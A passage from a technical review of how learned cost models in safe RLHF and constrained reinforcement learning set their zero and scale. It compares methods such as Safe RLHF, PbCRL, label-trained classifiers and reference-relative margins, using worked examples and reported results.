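In the toy case with a budget of 0, this objective rises with p up to 0.5. Beyond that point, any increase in p adds the same amount to the reward and 4λ times that amount to the penalty. Any λ above 1/4 therefore gives the correct answer, p = 0.5, so λ only needs to be large enough, not exact. But the threshold depends on the unit of cost. A λ of 0.3 works for costs of +2 and −2. If the costs are +1 and −1, λ must exceed 1/2, and with a λ of 0.3 the policy answers in full every time.

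Their Theorem 4.1 gives a general condition. Let R_max be a number that no reward exceeds in absolute value, and let ε be the amount by which the developer will tolerate going over budget. If

λ ≥ R_max/ε

then the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the budget by at most ε, and its average reward is at least as high as that of the best policy within the budget.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy for the penalised objective were more than ε over budget. Its penalty would be more than λε, which is at least R_max, and its reward could be at most R_max, so its total score would be below 0. The best policy within the budget incurs no penalty, so its score is its average reward, which the proof assumes is at least 0. It would therefore score higher than the supposed best policy.

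The condition depends on the units of both models because R_max is an amount of reward and ε is an amount of cost. In the toy case, R_max is 1, so a tolerance of 0.5 requires a λ of at least 2. With a budget of 0, this tolerance allows the policy to give full answers up to 62.5% of the time. If the costs are doubled, the same tolerance and λ allow full answers up to 56.25% of the time. Doubling the rewards instead would raise the required λ to 4.

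The assumption that the average reward is at least 0 is harder to justify, since a reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed zero. The toy case shows how it can fail. If the budget is −2, only a policy that always refuses can meet it. With ε at 3 and rewards of 1 and 0, the condition requires λ to be at least 1/3, and the best policy always refuses. Subtracting 0.5 from both rewards changes no comparison, but it lowers R_max to 0.5, so the condition allows a λ of 1/6. The best policy then always answers in full and goes 4 over budget, which is more than the theorem's limit of 3. Replacing R_max with the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards would repair the theorem, because an offset doesn't change that difference.

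Pandit and colleagues use a classifier's probability of harm as the cost, so the cost's unit does not come from comparisons, but their reward model is still a Bradley-Terry model. If rewards ranged up to 10, keeping the average probability of harm within 0.05 of the budget would require a λ of at least 200. In practice, they choose λ by trial and do not calculate R_max.

One of their experiments compares a λ fixed at 30 with one that varies between 3 and 10. The fixed λ kept every response below their safety threshold of 0.5 but made many responses less helpful. The varying λ left many replies to jailbreak prompts above the threshold. Since 30 is at least three times any value in the other range, the result may be due as much to the size of λ as to keeping it fixed. The loss of helpfulness is a little surprising, since the penalty should disappear once the average cost is within budget. One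 possible reason is that training estimates the average from small batches, some of which exceed the budget by chance.

The next table compares these methods with the adaptive multiplier.

| Method | Effect of adding k to every cost | Effect of multiplying every cost by s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight λ, no budget | None | Weight becomes sλ |
| Adaptive multiplier, budget 0 | Budget becomes −k | Same policies permitted |
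| Adaptive multiplier, budget b | Budget becomes b − k | Budget becomes b/s |
| Fixed penalty λ above budget b | Budget becomes b − k | Budget becomes b/s, penalty becomes sλ |

### When the gaps have the wrong shape

This assumes that learned costs equal true costs apart from one offset and one scale. That follows from the Bradley-Terry model only if annotators' errors match the logistic curve. If they don't, training can rank responses correctly but make some cost differences too large and others too small.

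Suppose annotators follow the logistic curve most of the time but click at random in 5% of comparisons. They will then pick the wrong response at least 2.5% of the time, however large the true difference. When annotators compare two responses directly, a true gap of 2 produces a learned gap of about 1.8, a gap of 4 produces about 3.1, and a gap of 8 produces about 3.7, which is roughly the maximum. The learned costs still rank the responses correctly, but they understate how much worse the worst ones are.

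The correct order is enough for choosing the least harmful response from a list, but an average also requires the correct distances. Suppose a policy gives five responses equally often:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Learned cost | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −0.6 |

Both rows rank the responses in the same order and put zero in the same place, so they agree about which responses are harmful. But with a budget of 0, the policy is over budget under the true costs and within budget under the learned costs. Multiplying the learned costs by a positive number can't fix this, because their average stays negative.

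Averages are especially sensitive to shape when costs vary widely. In Liu and colleagues' test, the policy with λ = 0.4 had an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.7. A modest error in the highest costs could easily have moved that average above 0.

### Heavy tails and the dead zone

According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, this kind of error is systematic in robotics. Accidents tend to cascade because a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to be near others, so its total cost can keep growing. Most episodes have low costs and a few have very high ones, which gives the distribution a heavy right tail. The paper argues that standard Bradley-Terry training produces a more symmetric distribution whose average is too low, which makes an unsafe policy appear to meet its budget. It illustrates the symmetry with the learned costs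 of 5,000 trajectories but does not derive it from the loss.

The paper's method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), also uses labels that mark each trajectory as safe or unsafe. Let C be a trajectory's total learned cost, with a budget of 0. The usual loss is −ln σ(−C) for a safe trajectory and −ln σ(C) for an unsafe one. PbCRL changes the second to

−ln σ(C − δ)

where δ is a positive number. Training now pushes unsafe trajectories beyond δ instead of just beyond 0, and the interval from 0 to δ is the "dead zone". If δ is 1 and an unsafe trajectory has a learned cost of 0.5, the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.97, and the upward push on C rises from 0.38 to 0.62.

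Lemma 3.1 shows that the dead zone always increases the upward push on an unsafe trajectory's cost. Theorem 3.2 shows that, with the same starting value and step size, the cost is higher after every training update with a dead zone than without one. The proof requires a step size below 4, which is no restriction in practice. Corollary 3.3 concludes that the dead zone produces a heavier right tail, meaning that for any positive z, a larger share of trajectories has a cost of at least z.

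That is a weak sense of "heavier tail", because adding the same number to the cost of every unsafe trajectory would satisfy it too. This is roughly what happens in the proof's setting. If u = C − δ, the new update for u is the same as the old update for C, so after long training the dead zone has raised each unsafe trajectory's cost by about δ, leaving the gaps between unsafe trajectories unchanged. In the example above, a δ of 2 would change the learned costs of D and E from 1 and 2 to 3 and 4. That would raise the average to 0.2, on the correct side of the budget, but the gap between D and E would still be too small to show that E is far worse. The proof also considers only the safety loss, whereas actual training adds the comparison loss and computes all the costs with one network. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether PbCRL recovers the shape of the true distribution.

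### Results in simulation

The main experiments use three navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. A robot has to reach a target, push a box or press a button, and each collision adds 1 to the cost. A program labelled the trajectories using their true costs, with 20,000 queries for each method. The standard Bradley-Terry baseline adapts Safe RLHF's cost model and also learns its zero from safety labels, so its errors cannot be due to a missing anchor. The table shows averages over five runs.

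| Task and true limit | Standard model: learned cost | Standard model: true cost | PbCRL: learned cost | PbCRL: true cost | Training on true costs: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 0.12 | 26.97 | 0.50 | 18.50 | 20.70 |
| Push, 35 | 1.62 | 41.85 | −0.73 | 34.86 | 36.17 |
| Button, 40 | −0.51 | 50.78 | −0.12 | 37.51 | 38.25 |

With the standard model, the learned average cost ended near its budget of 0, but the true cost was 20% to 35% over the limit. With PbCRL, the learned average cost also ended near 0, and the true cost stayed within the limit on all three tasks. PbCRL earned less reward than the standard model: 23.4 versus 24.3 on Goal, 3.2 versus 4.1 on Push, and 8.7 versus 9.0 on Button.

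Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to these results. On Button, the standard cost model was more accurate than PbCRL's, at 82% compared with 80%, yet its policy went 27% over the limit. The team also measured the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. PbCRL's distance was lower on every task, such as 16.8 against 42.7 on Goal. This supports the claim that its costs are closer to the true ones, but the distance also depends on differences in average and spread, not only in shape.

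Violations were smaller on three tasks where a simulated body must run without exceeding a speed limit. The true cost limit was 5, and the standard model's policies had costs of 5.58, 4.91 and 5.89, compared with 4.66, 4.62 and 4.85 for PbCRL. This fits the argument about cascades, since briefly running too fast need not lead to further violations, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In two simulated driving tasks with a limit of 0.1, PbCRL's costs were 0.07 and 0.08, while the standard model's policies exceeded the limit in both.

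The program that labelled the trajectories never made a mistake, which affects how far the results generalise. Skalse and colleagues proved that error-free comparisons reveal the order of trajectories but generally not the distances between them. The standard model's distances therefore had to come from the network and the training procedure. Annotators with logistic noise would reveal distances in principle, but hardly at all when the differences are this large. If β is 1 and two episodes differ by 20 collisions, annotators would choose wrongly about once in 500 million comparisons.

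The team also tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B with Safe RLHF's human labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged PbCRL's responses more harmless than the comparison responses 82.1% of the time, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF. The win rates for helpfulness were 80.7% and 79.4%, respectively, and the average learned costs were almost equal, at −3.03 and −2.97. The results are encouraging, but the team calls the experiment preliminary, and the argument about cascades does not obviously apply to single replies.

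### Choosing the width of the dead zone

The width δ is in log-odds, like the learned cost C, because the formula σ(C − δ) subtracts one from the other. If the costs that fit the comparisons were twice as large, a δ of 1 would be half as wide relative to the gaps between trajectories. The comparisons do not determine how many log-odds should separate an unsafe trajectory from the boundary, so δ has to be chosen.

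The choice has a large effect on the final policy:

| δ | Goal: true cost (limit 20) | Goal: reward | Push: true cost (limit 35) | Push: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 | 24.55 | 42.50 | 4.15 |
| 0.1 | 27.46 | 24.79 | 40.26 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 23.41 | 34.86 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 16.49 | 22.51 | 30.91 | 2.96 |

True cost falls steadily as δ rises, much as it would if the developer tightened the budget. The team chose δ = 1 because it gave the smallest Wasserstein distance and the best balance of reward and safety, but both criteria require the true costs, which a developer who needs to learn costs from people doesn't have. They also tried lowering the standard model's limit on Goal from 20 to 18, 15 and 10, which reduced the true cost but gave a worse trade-off than PbCRL. They object to this approach because developers would not know the true limit, but much the same objection applies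 to choosing δ.

A dead zone also changes which doubtful trajectories get a positive cost. If half the labels for a kind of trajectory are "safe" and half are "unsafe", the usual safety loss is smallest at a cost of 0, but with a dead zone it is smallest at δ/2. With δ = 1, a trajectory gets a positive cost once its chance of an "unsafe" label exceeds about 41%, rather than 50%. This lower threshold may explain part of the method's extra caution.

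PbCRL reduces its dependence on the initial choice of δ by adjusting it while the policy trains. It compares the share of new trajectories with positive learned costs to the share labeled unsafe, and changes δ to bring the two together. Updating the cost model and δ on new labels helped considerably. With only the initial training, the policy had a true cost of 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, over the limit on both. But matching these shares can't determine an average. In the five-response example, 40% of responses are harmful under both the true and the learned costs, although only the true average is over budget.

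Another part of the loss acts on the scale. It rewards the model for spreading out its costs, through the term

−ζ Var(C)/H

where H is the entropy of the preference labels and ζ is a weight. On Goal, the final true cost was 18.4 without this term and 18.5 with ζ = 0.001, but halfway through training it was 24.8 without the term and 18.4 with it. This is what the scaling argument predicts for a budget of 0, where wider costs speed up the multiplier and leave the permitted policies unchanged. Raising ζ to 0.01 made training unstable. The final reward fell from 23.4 to 6.5, and the true cost rose to 21.9, over the limit.

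## Fixing the zero with safe and unsafe labels

To find where zero lies, a developer needs some judgement other than a comparison between two responses to the same prompt. The simplest is an annotator's label of a single response as safe or unsafe. Safe RLHF collects these labels alongside its comparisons and trains the cost model on both.

Annotators for Dai and colleagues first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the three to six responses to each prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness.

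### The cost loss, term by term

Let s be +1 if annotators labelled a response unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. For a pair in which y_w is the more harmful response and y_l the less harmful one, the loss is

−ln σ(c(y_w) − c(y_l)) − ln σ(s_w c(y_w)) − ln σ(s_l c(y_l))

The subscripts stand for "win" and "lose", and the response that wins here is the worse one.

The first term is the ordinary comparison loss. The other two terms, one for each label, push the costs of unsafe responses above 0 and the costs of safe responses below 0.

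Dai and colleagues point out that the label terms are comparisons too. Each one compares a response y with a hypothetical response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0 for every prompt. Nobody has to write y₀ or know what it would contain. Labeling y unsafe amounts to judging it more harmful than y₀, and the Bradley-Terry model gives this a probability of σ(c(y) − 0), or σ(c(y)).

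These label terms remove the freedom to add a single offset to every cost. In the toy case, the full answer has a cost of +2 and the refusal has a cost of −2. Suppose annotators label the full answer unsafe and the refusal safe. Adding k to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.018, but the two label terms sum to 0.25 when k is 0, 0.36 when k is 1, and 1.32 when k is 3 or −3.

Safe and unsafe labels also remove the per-prompt offset. Each label concerns one response, so f(x) does not cancel as it does when two responses to the same prompt are compared. In the comparison graph, y₀ is an extra point with a line to every labelled response. One labelled response in each component is enough to connect the whole dataset, and because y₀ has a cost of 0 by definition, no free constant remains.

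The bias in the cost model's last layer, which comparisons leave at its starting value, now has a gradient. Raising every cost by a small amount changes the label loss at a rate equal to

the sum of σ(c) over all labelled responses − the number of unsafe labels

Without a penalty on squared outputs, training moves the bias until the average of σ(c) over the training responses equals the share that annotators labelled unsafe. This holds however many comparisons the dataset contains.

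This assumes unlimited labels. With one label per response, many prompts will have only safe responses, and for those prompts the labels push every cost down without limit. The labels determine the sign of these costs, but their magnitude depends on the penalty and on how the network generalises.

Labels also change the scale. With one comparison, no labels and a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the final gap between the two responses is 3.9. Labelling one response unsafe and the other safe increases the gap to about 6.8. The criticism in the HC-RLHF paper that the label terms inflate costs therefore has merit. For a budget of 0, though, this inflation matters much less than losing the zero point that separates safe from unsafe responses.

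### What the labels assume

With labels, a cost of 0 means that annotators are equally likely to call the response safe or unsafe. This requires labels and comparisons to be equally noisy, because one score has to predict both. People may easily see which of two responses is worse and still disagree about how bad a response must be to count as unsafe.

Suppose annotators label response A unsafe 20% of the time and response B 45% of the time, but 99.9% of them judge B worse. The labels imply costs of −1.4 and −0.2, a gap of 1.2, while the comparisons imply a gap of 6.9. With one comparison term for every two label terms, as in Safe RLHF, the best fit is about −2.1 for A and +0.2 for B. B is then classified as unsafe, although most annotators labeled it safe. The average of σ(c) over the two responses is still 32.5%, which matches the labels, so the error affects individual responses near zero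 but not the overall level.

The loss also assumes that the border is the same for every prompt. If annotators apply a stricter standard to questions about weapons than to those about medicine, y₀ is milder for weapons, and equally harmful responses will have different costs in the two topics. The border also depends on the written guidelines. One of the 14 categories covers controversial topics and politics, and removing it would lower the costs of political answers.

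### Averages below zero

An average cost can be hard to interpret even when the zero is correct. Suppose half of a policy's responses have a cost of −4 and half have a cost of +3. The average is −0.5, which meets a budget of 0, but annotators would call each response with a cost of +3 unsafe about 95% of the time. In an extreme case, 99% of responses could have a cost of +0.1, slightly on the unsafe side, and the other 1% could have a cost of −20. The average would still be about −0.1.

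Dai and colleagues introduce the adjustable budget as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but these examples show that the budget and that probability are only loosely connected. A developer who wants to limit the probability could average σ(c) instead of c. In the first example the average is 0.485, so annotators would label about 48.5% of responses unsafe. This calculation makes sense only if the cost model has learned from safe and unsafe labels, since an offset would change every σ(c).

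### Results over three rounds

Dai and colleagues tested each round's cost model on held-out judgements. They also trained a single cost model on a balanced mixture of data from all three rounds.

| Accuracy of the cost model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the more harmful of two responses | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Telling safe from unsafe responses | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

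Adding a constant to every score would leave the upper row unchanged, so only the lower row tests whether the zero is in the right place. The lower row falls after the first round, probably because the data became harder. From the second round, the prompts included adversarial ones, and the responses came from a policy that had already had safety training, so more of the responses were probably near the border between safe and unsafe.

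The policy's share of harmful responses also fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Annotators judged the responses directly, so these figures do not depend on the cost model's zero. They do not isolate the effect of the labels, though, because the three rounds also introduced new prompts and lower budgets. On the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings, harmlessness rose by 238 points when people compared the models' responses and by 268 when GPT-4 did. Elo has the same unknown offset as a cost model, which the team fixed by setting the starting model's rating to 1,000.

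To test the combination of comparisons and labels, Dai and colleagues also trained a policy using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost. In GPT-4's evaluation, harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF's cost model. Their explanation is that comparisons give the direction of improvement, while labels allow the multiplier to balance helpfulness and harm. This is plausible because a classifier is trained to label two dangerous responses as unsafe but not to rank them, so a policy that gives dangerous answers gets little guidance towards less dangerous ones.

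Safe RLHF also describes a version without the safe and unsafe labels, but that version stops updating the multiplier λ as well. The method then reduces to a fixed weight on cost, which did worse than the full method. The result does not show how an adaptive λ would have performed with a cost model trained only on comparisons.

### Do comparisons outweigh the labels?

Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's loss can push the costs of safe responses above zero. When both responses in a pair are safe, the comparison still pushes up the cost of the worse one. A prompt with K responses has K(K−1)/2 comparisons but only K labels, so the comparisons carry more weight relative to the labels as K grows.

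Their example has a very safe response y₁ with a cost fixed at −0.9, and a response y₂ that is also safe but somewhat worse. The part of the loss that involves y₂'s cost is

−N ln σ(c₂ + 0.9) − K ln σ(−c₂)

where N is the number of comparisons. Five responses give N = 10 and K = 5, and the loss is then smallest at a c₂ of about 0.1. The safe response has ended up on the unsafe side.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on holding y₁'s cost at −0.9. Training can also widen the gap by lowering that cost, which reduces the loss from y₁'s safe label too. The next table adds y₁'s label terms, lets both costs vary, and divides the loss by K.

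| Cost of y₁ | Cost of y₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | +0.12 | 1.71 |
| −3 | −1 | 0.62 |
| −6 | −3 | 0.15 |

Lowering both costs by the same amount doesn't change the comparison term but reduces both label terms, so the best fit can never have a positive c₂. Adding a penalty of 0.01 times each squared cost makes the best fit finite, with c₁ at about −4.9 and c₂ at about −1.9. The coefficient would have to exceed about 0.34 to make c₂ positive, and Dai and colleagues never used more than 0.01.

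The label count is also wrong for Safe RLHF. Its loss adds two label terms for every pair, so a response that appears in four comparisons has its label counted four times. Five responses produce 10 comparison terms and 20 label terms, and the ratio is the same for any number of responses K. With this count, y₂'s best cost is −0.45 even if y₁ stays at −0.9. The example also leaves out comparisons between y₂ and the unsafe response in the same set, which would lower y₂'s cost further.

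Pandit and colleagues offer a second argument in an appendix. They take a safe response with a cost of −0.92 and an unsafe one with a cost of 2.61, which is the correct order, and report that Safe RLHF's loss is still about 12.2. However, they use y_w for the safe response, whereas Safe RLHF uses it for the more harmful one, so their formula penalises the correct order. With Safe RLHF's convention, the loss is 0.44. Even with the roles reversed, it is only 3.96, so the reported 12.2 does not follow from the costs they give.

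A safe response can still end up above zero, as response B did in the earlier example. That happened because the noisy labels conflicted with the consistent comparisons. Adding responses to a prompt does not make this conflict worse in the way Pandit and colleagues describe.

### A cost model trained only on labels

Pandit and colleagues train on safe and unsafe labels alone, with no harm comparisons. They fine-tune the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, with a new output layer, on 2,500 human-labelled prompts and responses. The examples include jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and harmless answers that contain alarming words. Annotators label as unsafe any information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user seems to intend.

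The model's output is a probability between 0 and 1, so both the zero and the unit have a meaning. If the probabilities are accurate, the average cost is the expected share of unsafe responses, and a budget of 0.05 allows 5% of responses to be unsafe. The half-and-half policy above, which had an average cost of −0.5, would average 0.485 on this scale, far over that budget.

The team collected 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy and scored them with both cost models. Their classifier marked 786 as safe, and people agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 as safe, and people agreed on 86. Both models' safe labels were right about 91% of the time, but Safe RLHF's model missed at least seven in eight of the safe responses.

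The same pattern appeared on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. People counted 179 correct refusals of the harmful prompts by the Safe RLHF policy, but only 14 counted as correct under Safe RLHF's cost model, which apparently scored most refusals as unsafe.

For a fairer comparison, Pandit and colleagues retrained their classifier on Safe RLHF's training data and tested both models on 1,000 examples from its test set.

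| | Safe responses identified (of 466) | Unsafe responses identified (of 534) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 44 | 534 |
| Classifier trained on labels | 444 | 526 |

Safe RLHF's model is right 57.8% of the time here, barely better than calling everything unsafe. This is hard to reconcile with the 85.8% that Dai and colleagues reported for their model of all three rounds. Both models were trained with the same loss, so the loss alone can't explain the difference. All the errors are in one direction, as they would be with a positive offset. A higher cut-off would correct many of them if the model still ranks most unsafe responses above most safe ones, but no cut-off will help if it ranks them badly.

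Better classification led to safer policies. The team trained policies with every combination of cost model and training objective, then tested them on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 jailbreak prompts. Safe RLHF's objective adjusts the multiplier, while the team's own uses a fixed penalty above the budget. People and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, judged the responses.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe, according to people | Safe and helpful, according to people | Safe, according to WildGuard |
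|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| Labels only | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Labels only | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing only the cost model raised the share of safe responses by 14 points under the adaptive multiplier and by 24 under the fixed penalty. When people compared responses to 1,172 prompts for harmlessness, they preferred the full method on 677 and Safe RLHF on 455, with 40 ties.

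### Why the two papers disagree about classifiers

Dai and colleagues found that a classifier made a poor cost model, and Pandit and colleagues found that it made a better one. The two results are not directly comparable, because Pandit and colleagues changed the starting model and the training data along with the loss. Safe RLHF's cost model started from LLaMA-7B, which had no safety training, while Pandit and colleagues started from a chat model that already had some. For the policy experiments, they also wrote training examples specifically about jailbreaks and misleading keywords, and then tested on jailbreaks. A cost model with Safe RLHF's loss might have improved just as much with the same starting model and data.

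The two teams also measured success differently. Pandit and colleagues mostly counted safe and unsafe responses, which is the distinction a classifier learns. Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two responses was less harmful, which favours a cost model that can also rank responses within the safe and unsafe groups. A classifier's probability barely distinguishes between very harmful responses. If the raw output falls from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982, so the policy gains almost nothing from becoming less harmful.

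Both findings may therefore be correct. Labels are better for counting unsafe responses and comparisons are better for ranking them, which is a reason to use both. Settling the question would require training three cost models from the same starting point on the same responses, one with labels, one with comparisons and one with both, and then training a policy with each.

### Using labels only to measure the level

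A developer can also train the cost model without safe and unsafe labels and use the labels only to measure a policy's average cost, as Du and colleagues do when they update λ.

Their procedure samples n responses from the current policy and asks m annotators to label each one. If u of the m annotators call a response unsafe, its estimated cost is the log-odds of that share,

ln(u/(m − u))

and the average over the n responses is the estimated cost of the policy. If 3 of 10 annotators call a response unsafe, its estimated cost is −0.85. The method assumes that the chance of an unsafe label is σ(c), with the same c that governs comparisons, so it needs equal noise just as Safe RLHF does.

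The formula gives an infinite estimate when all the annotators agree, minus infinity if they all call the response safe and plus infinity if they all call it unsafe. One such response makes the average infinite, and if the sample contains both kinds, the average is undefined. Du and colleagues keep λ between 0 and a fixed maximum, so a single response that every annotator calls safe could send λ to 0. Unanimous labels would be common in practice. If a response's true cost is −4, ten annotators will all call it safe about 83% of the time, and even a hundred will do so about 16% of the time.

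A common remedy is to add half a label to both the safe and unsafe counts, which gives ln((u + 0.5)/(m − u + 0.5)). Ten unanimous "safe" labels then produce an estimate of −3.0. But this pulls extreme costs towards zero. For a response with a true cost of −4 and ten annotators, the estimate would average about −2.8. The estimates would therefore understate both how safe a mostly very safe policy is and how unsafe a bad policy's worst responses are.

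Du and colleagues prove that their policy approaches the best one, with an error that includes one term that shrinks as 1/√n and another that shrinks as 1/√m. More responses therefore can't make up for too few annotators on each. If the budget limited the share of unsafe responses instead of the average cost, one label per response would be enough and no infinities would arise. However, raising λ is guaranteed to lower the average cost but not the share of unsafe responses.

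Their experiments used fixed multipliers or a cost model released by Dai and colleagues, so they do not test this procedure. Adjusting λ with the released model, starting from the policy trained with λ = 2, took less than an hour and improved the results considerably. The main evaluation also used a cost model from Dai and colleagues, so any error in the zero that the two models share would affect both training and evaluation.

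### Calibrating a cut-off after training

If a developer already has a cost model trained on comparisons, a small set of labels can locate the border afterwards. The developer scores the labelled responses and fits

P(unsafe) = σ(a·c + k)

by choosing the a and k that make the labels most probable. The border is where a·c + k is 0, which is at c = −k/a. Fitting a as well as k allows labels and comparisons to have different amounts of noise. The cost model itself doesn't change, so this avoids the inflated gaps that label terms can cause during training.

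Labels on borderline responses are the most useful. If a is known to be 1, 400 labels on responses near the border give an estimate of k with a standard error of about 0.1. The standard error rises to nearly 0.4 if the responses all have costs near 4 or −4, because the developer would have predicted almost all of those labels correctly.

A single cut-off can correct one offset for the whole dataset, but not a separate offset for each prompt. Model B in the earlier table of poison and headache responses gives the poison instructions a cost of −3 and careful headache advice a cost of −2. Any cut-off low enough to flag the instructions also flags the advice. A separate cut-off for each topic would help if the developer could sort prompts by topic and label enough responses in each. Training on the labels is more flexible, because the network can learn how the border between safe and unsafe depends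 on the prompt.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, checked whether a cost of 0 separated safe answers from unsafe ones in a trained cost model. They compared the model's costs with annotators' safety grades, on a scale where 3 or below meant unsafe. A cost of 0 fell between grades 3 and 4, which matches the annotators' line between unsafe and safe.

The check supports using labels, but it covers only average costs at each grade and could miss offsets on particular topics. Ji and colleagues conclude more broadly that individual costs are meaningful even though the model learned from pairwise rankings, and they cite similar findings by the developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. But Ji and colleagues' cost model also learned from safety labels, which can explain the correct zero. The cost loss printed in the paper contains only the label terms. This is probably a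 mistake, because the text describes those terms as an addition to the comparison loss.

### Severity grades

Safe and unsafe labels fix the zero, but the unit is still log-odds, so its size depends on how consistent annotators are. Grades of severity could fix the unit too. Ji and colleagues sort unsafe answers into three levels. Minor harm breaks no law and can be addressed with simple personal measures. Moderate harm may seriously injure or kill individuals and requires professional or government help. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. Their privacy examples, from minor to severe, are revealing a friend's contact details, disclosing someone's health records, and a breach that exposes millions of records.

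A cost model could treat each boundary between levels as another imagined response:

P(at least moderate) = σ(c − t₂) and P(severe) = σ(c − t₃)

with t₂ and t₃ learned from the grades. The developer could then measure costs in multiples of t₂, the distance from the border of safety to the border of moderate harm. Suppose t₂ is 4 and a response costs 6, or 1.5 of these units. If the annotators had been half as consistent, t₂ would be 2 and the response would cost 3, which is still 1.5 units. A budget in these units would keep its meaning when the annotators' consistency changed, provided that the change affected grades and comparisons equally.

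Ji and colleagues use the grades for a different purpose, to train a moderation model that filters responses. The model distinguishes safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy, and its accuracy is 85% when it must also identify the level of harm. It finds only 47% of minor harm cases, compared with 85% of moderate and 64% of severe ones. Minor harm is the grade closest to safe, so a cost scale based on these grades would probably be least reliable near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

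The grades would not measure how much worse one level of harm is than another. The distance between t₂ and t₃ reflects how easily annotators tell moderate from severe harm, and they may find the difference obvious without thinking it is large. A developer would still have to decide how many minor harms are as bad as one severe harm, because an average cost trades them off.

### Labels on trajectories

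In robotics, labels usually apply to stretches of behaviour instead of single responses. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri assume the developer knows the budget but not the cost function. An evaluator watches a run divided into segments and labels a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it. The method has to infer which states were unsafe.

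It assumes that every state-action pair costs either 0 or 1. This fixes both the offset and the scale, because the total cost is then the number of unsafe steps (ignoring discounting), and a budget of 40 allows 40 unsafe steps. Training gives each pair the label of its segment and fits an ordinary classifier. With enough data, a pair's estimated chance of being safe is the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments, and the method gives the pair a cost of 1 if that share is below one half.

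This method overestimates some costs. A harmless state that often comes just before a collision might appear in 20 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones, so the method would count it as unsafe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so the method does not underestimate its cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, any policy that meets the budget under the learned costs also meets it under the true ones. Shorter segments reduce the overestimate, and labelling single steps removes it, but both require more work from the evaluator.

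In a simulated navigation task with a budget of 40, their policies had an average true cost of 35.1, close to the 34.2 of a policy trained on the true costs. When a car replaced the simple robot, the averages were 41.3 and 41.7, both slightly over budget. Knowing the unit thus gave the budget roughly its intended meaning. The drawback is that a light scrape and a serious crash both count as 1.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) introduces PreSa, a method that does not use a cost function. PreSa learns from comparisons of how well the agent did its task and from safe or unsafe labels on segments. It leaves out comparisons of harm because these are scarce and expensive to collect. Each segment gets a score based on how much more likely it is under the new policy than under a reference policy, and a constraint requires these scores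 to agree with the safety labels with an average probability of at least δ.

This constraint contains no learned cost, so an offset cannot distort it. But δ limits disagreement with the labels on existing data, so a developer cannot treat it as a budget for the harm the new policy does. In Gong and colleagues' simulations, the safety labels came from a threshold on the true cost, so someone had to choose the limit before training began. PreSa's policies were at least as safe as those of methods with access to the true costs.

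## Setting the budget relative to a reference policy or response

A developer who has no safety labels can ask how much less harmful the new policy is than an existing one, which comparisons can answer. The constraint is then

E_π[c] − E_ref[c] ≤ −m

where E_ref[c] is the average cost of the reference policy, usually the model before safety training. The number m is the margin, the amount by which the new policy has to lower the average cost.

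### What cancels and what remains

Adding f(x) to every cost raises both averages by E[f(x)], provided that both use the same prompts. The difference between them stays the same, and so does the multiplier λ, which now depends on that difference. The offset cancels separately for each prompt, so a developer can also set a margin for a single topic, whereas an absolute budget for that topic would depend on the topic's own offset.

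The two averages have to use the same prompts. In the earlier example, medical prompts had an offset of +3 and weapons prompts an offset of −3. If the developer measured the reference on an even mix and the new policy on a mix with 75% medical prompts, the new policy's cost would look 1.5 too high, and a margin of 2 would effectively be 3.5.

The effect of a given margin still depends on the unit of cost. In the toy case, where the average cost is 4p − 2, a reference with p = 0.8 has an average cost of 1.2. A margin of 2 then requires 4p − 2 ≤ −0.8, so p can be at most 0.3. Adding a constant to all the costs doesn't change this limit. But if the costs are doubled and the margin stays at 2, the requirement becomes 8p − 4 ≤ 0.4, and p can be as high as 0.55.

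### Margins in practice

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this constraint, partly because it is invariant to f(x). The paper scores safety instead of harm, so its safety score is the negative of the cost.

Their method finds λ before training the policy. In terms of costs, let

h(x,y) = E_ref[c] − m − c(x,y)

which is positive when a response beats the required average. The best λ is the non-negative value at which the following function is lowest:

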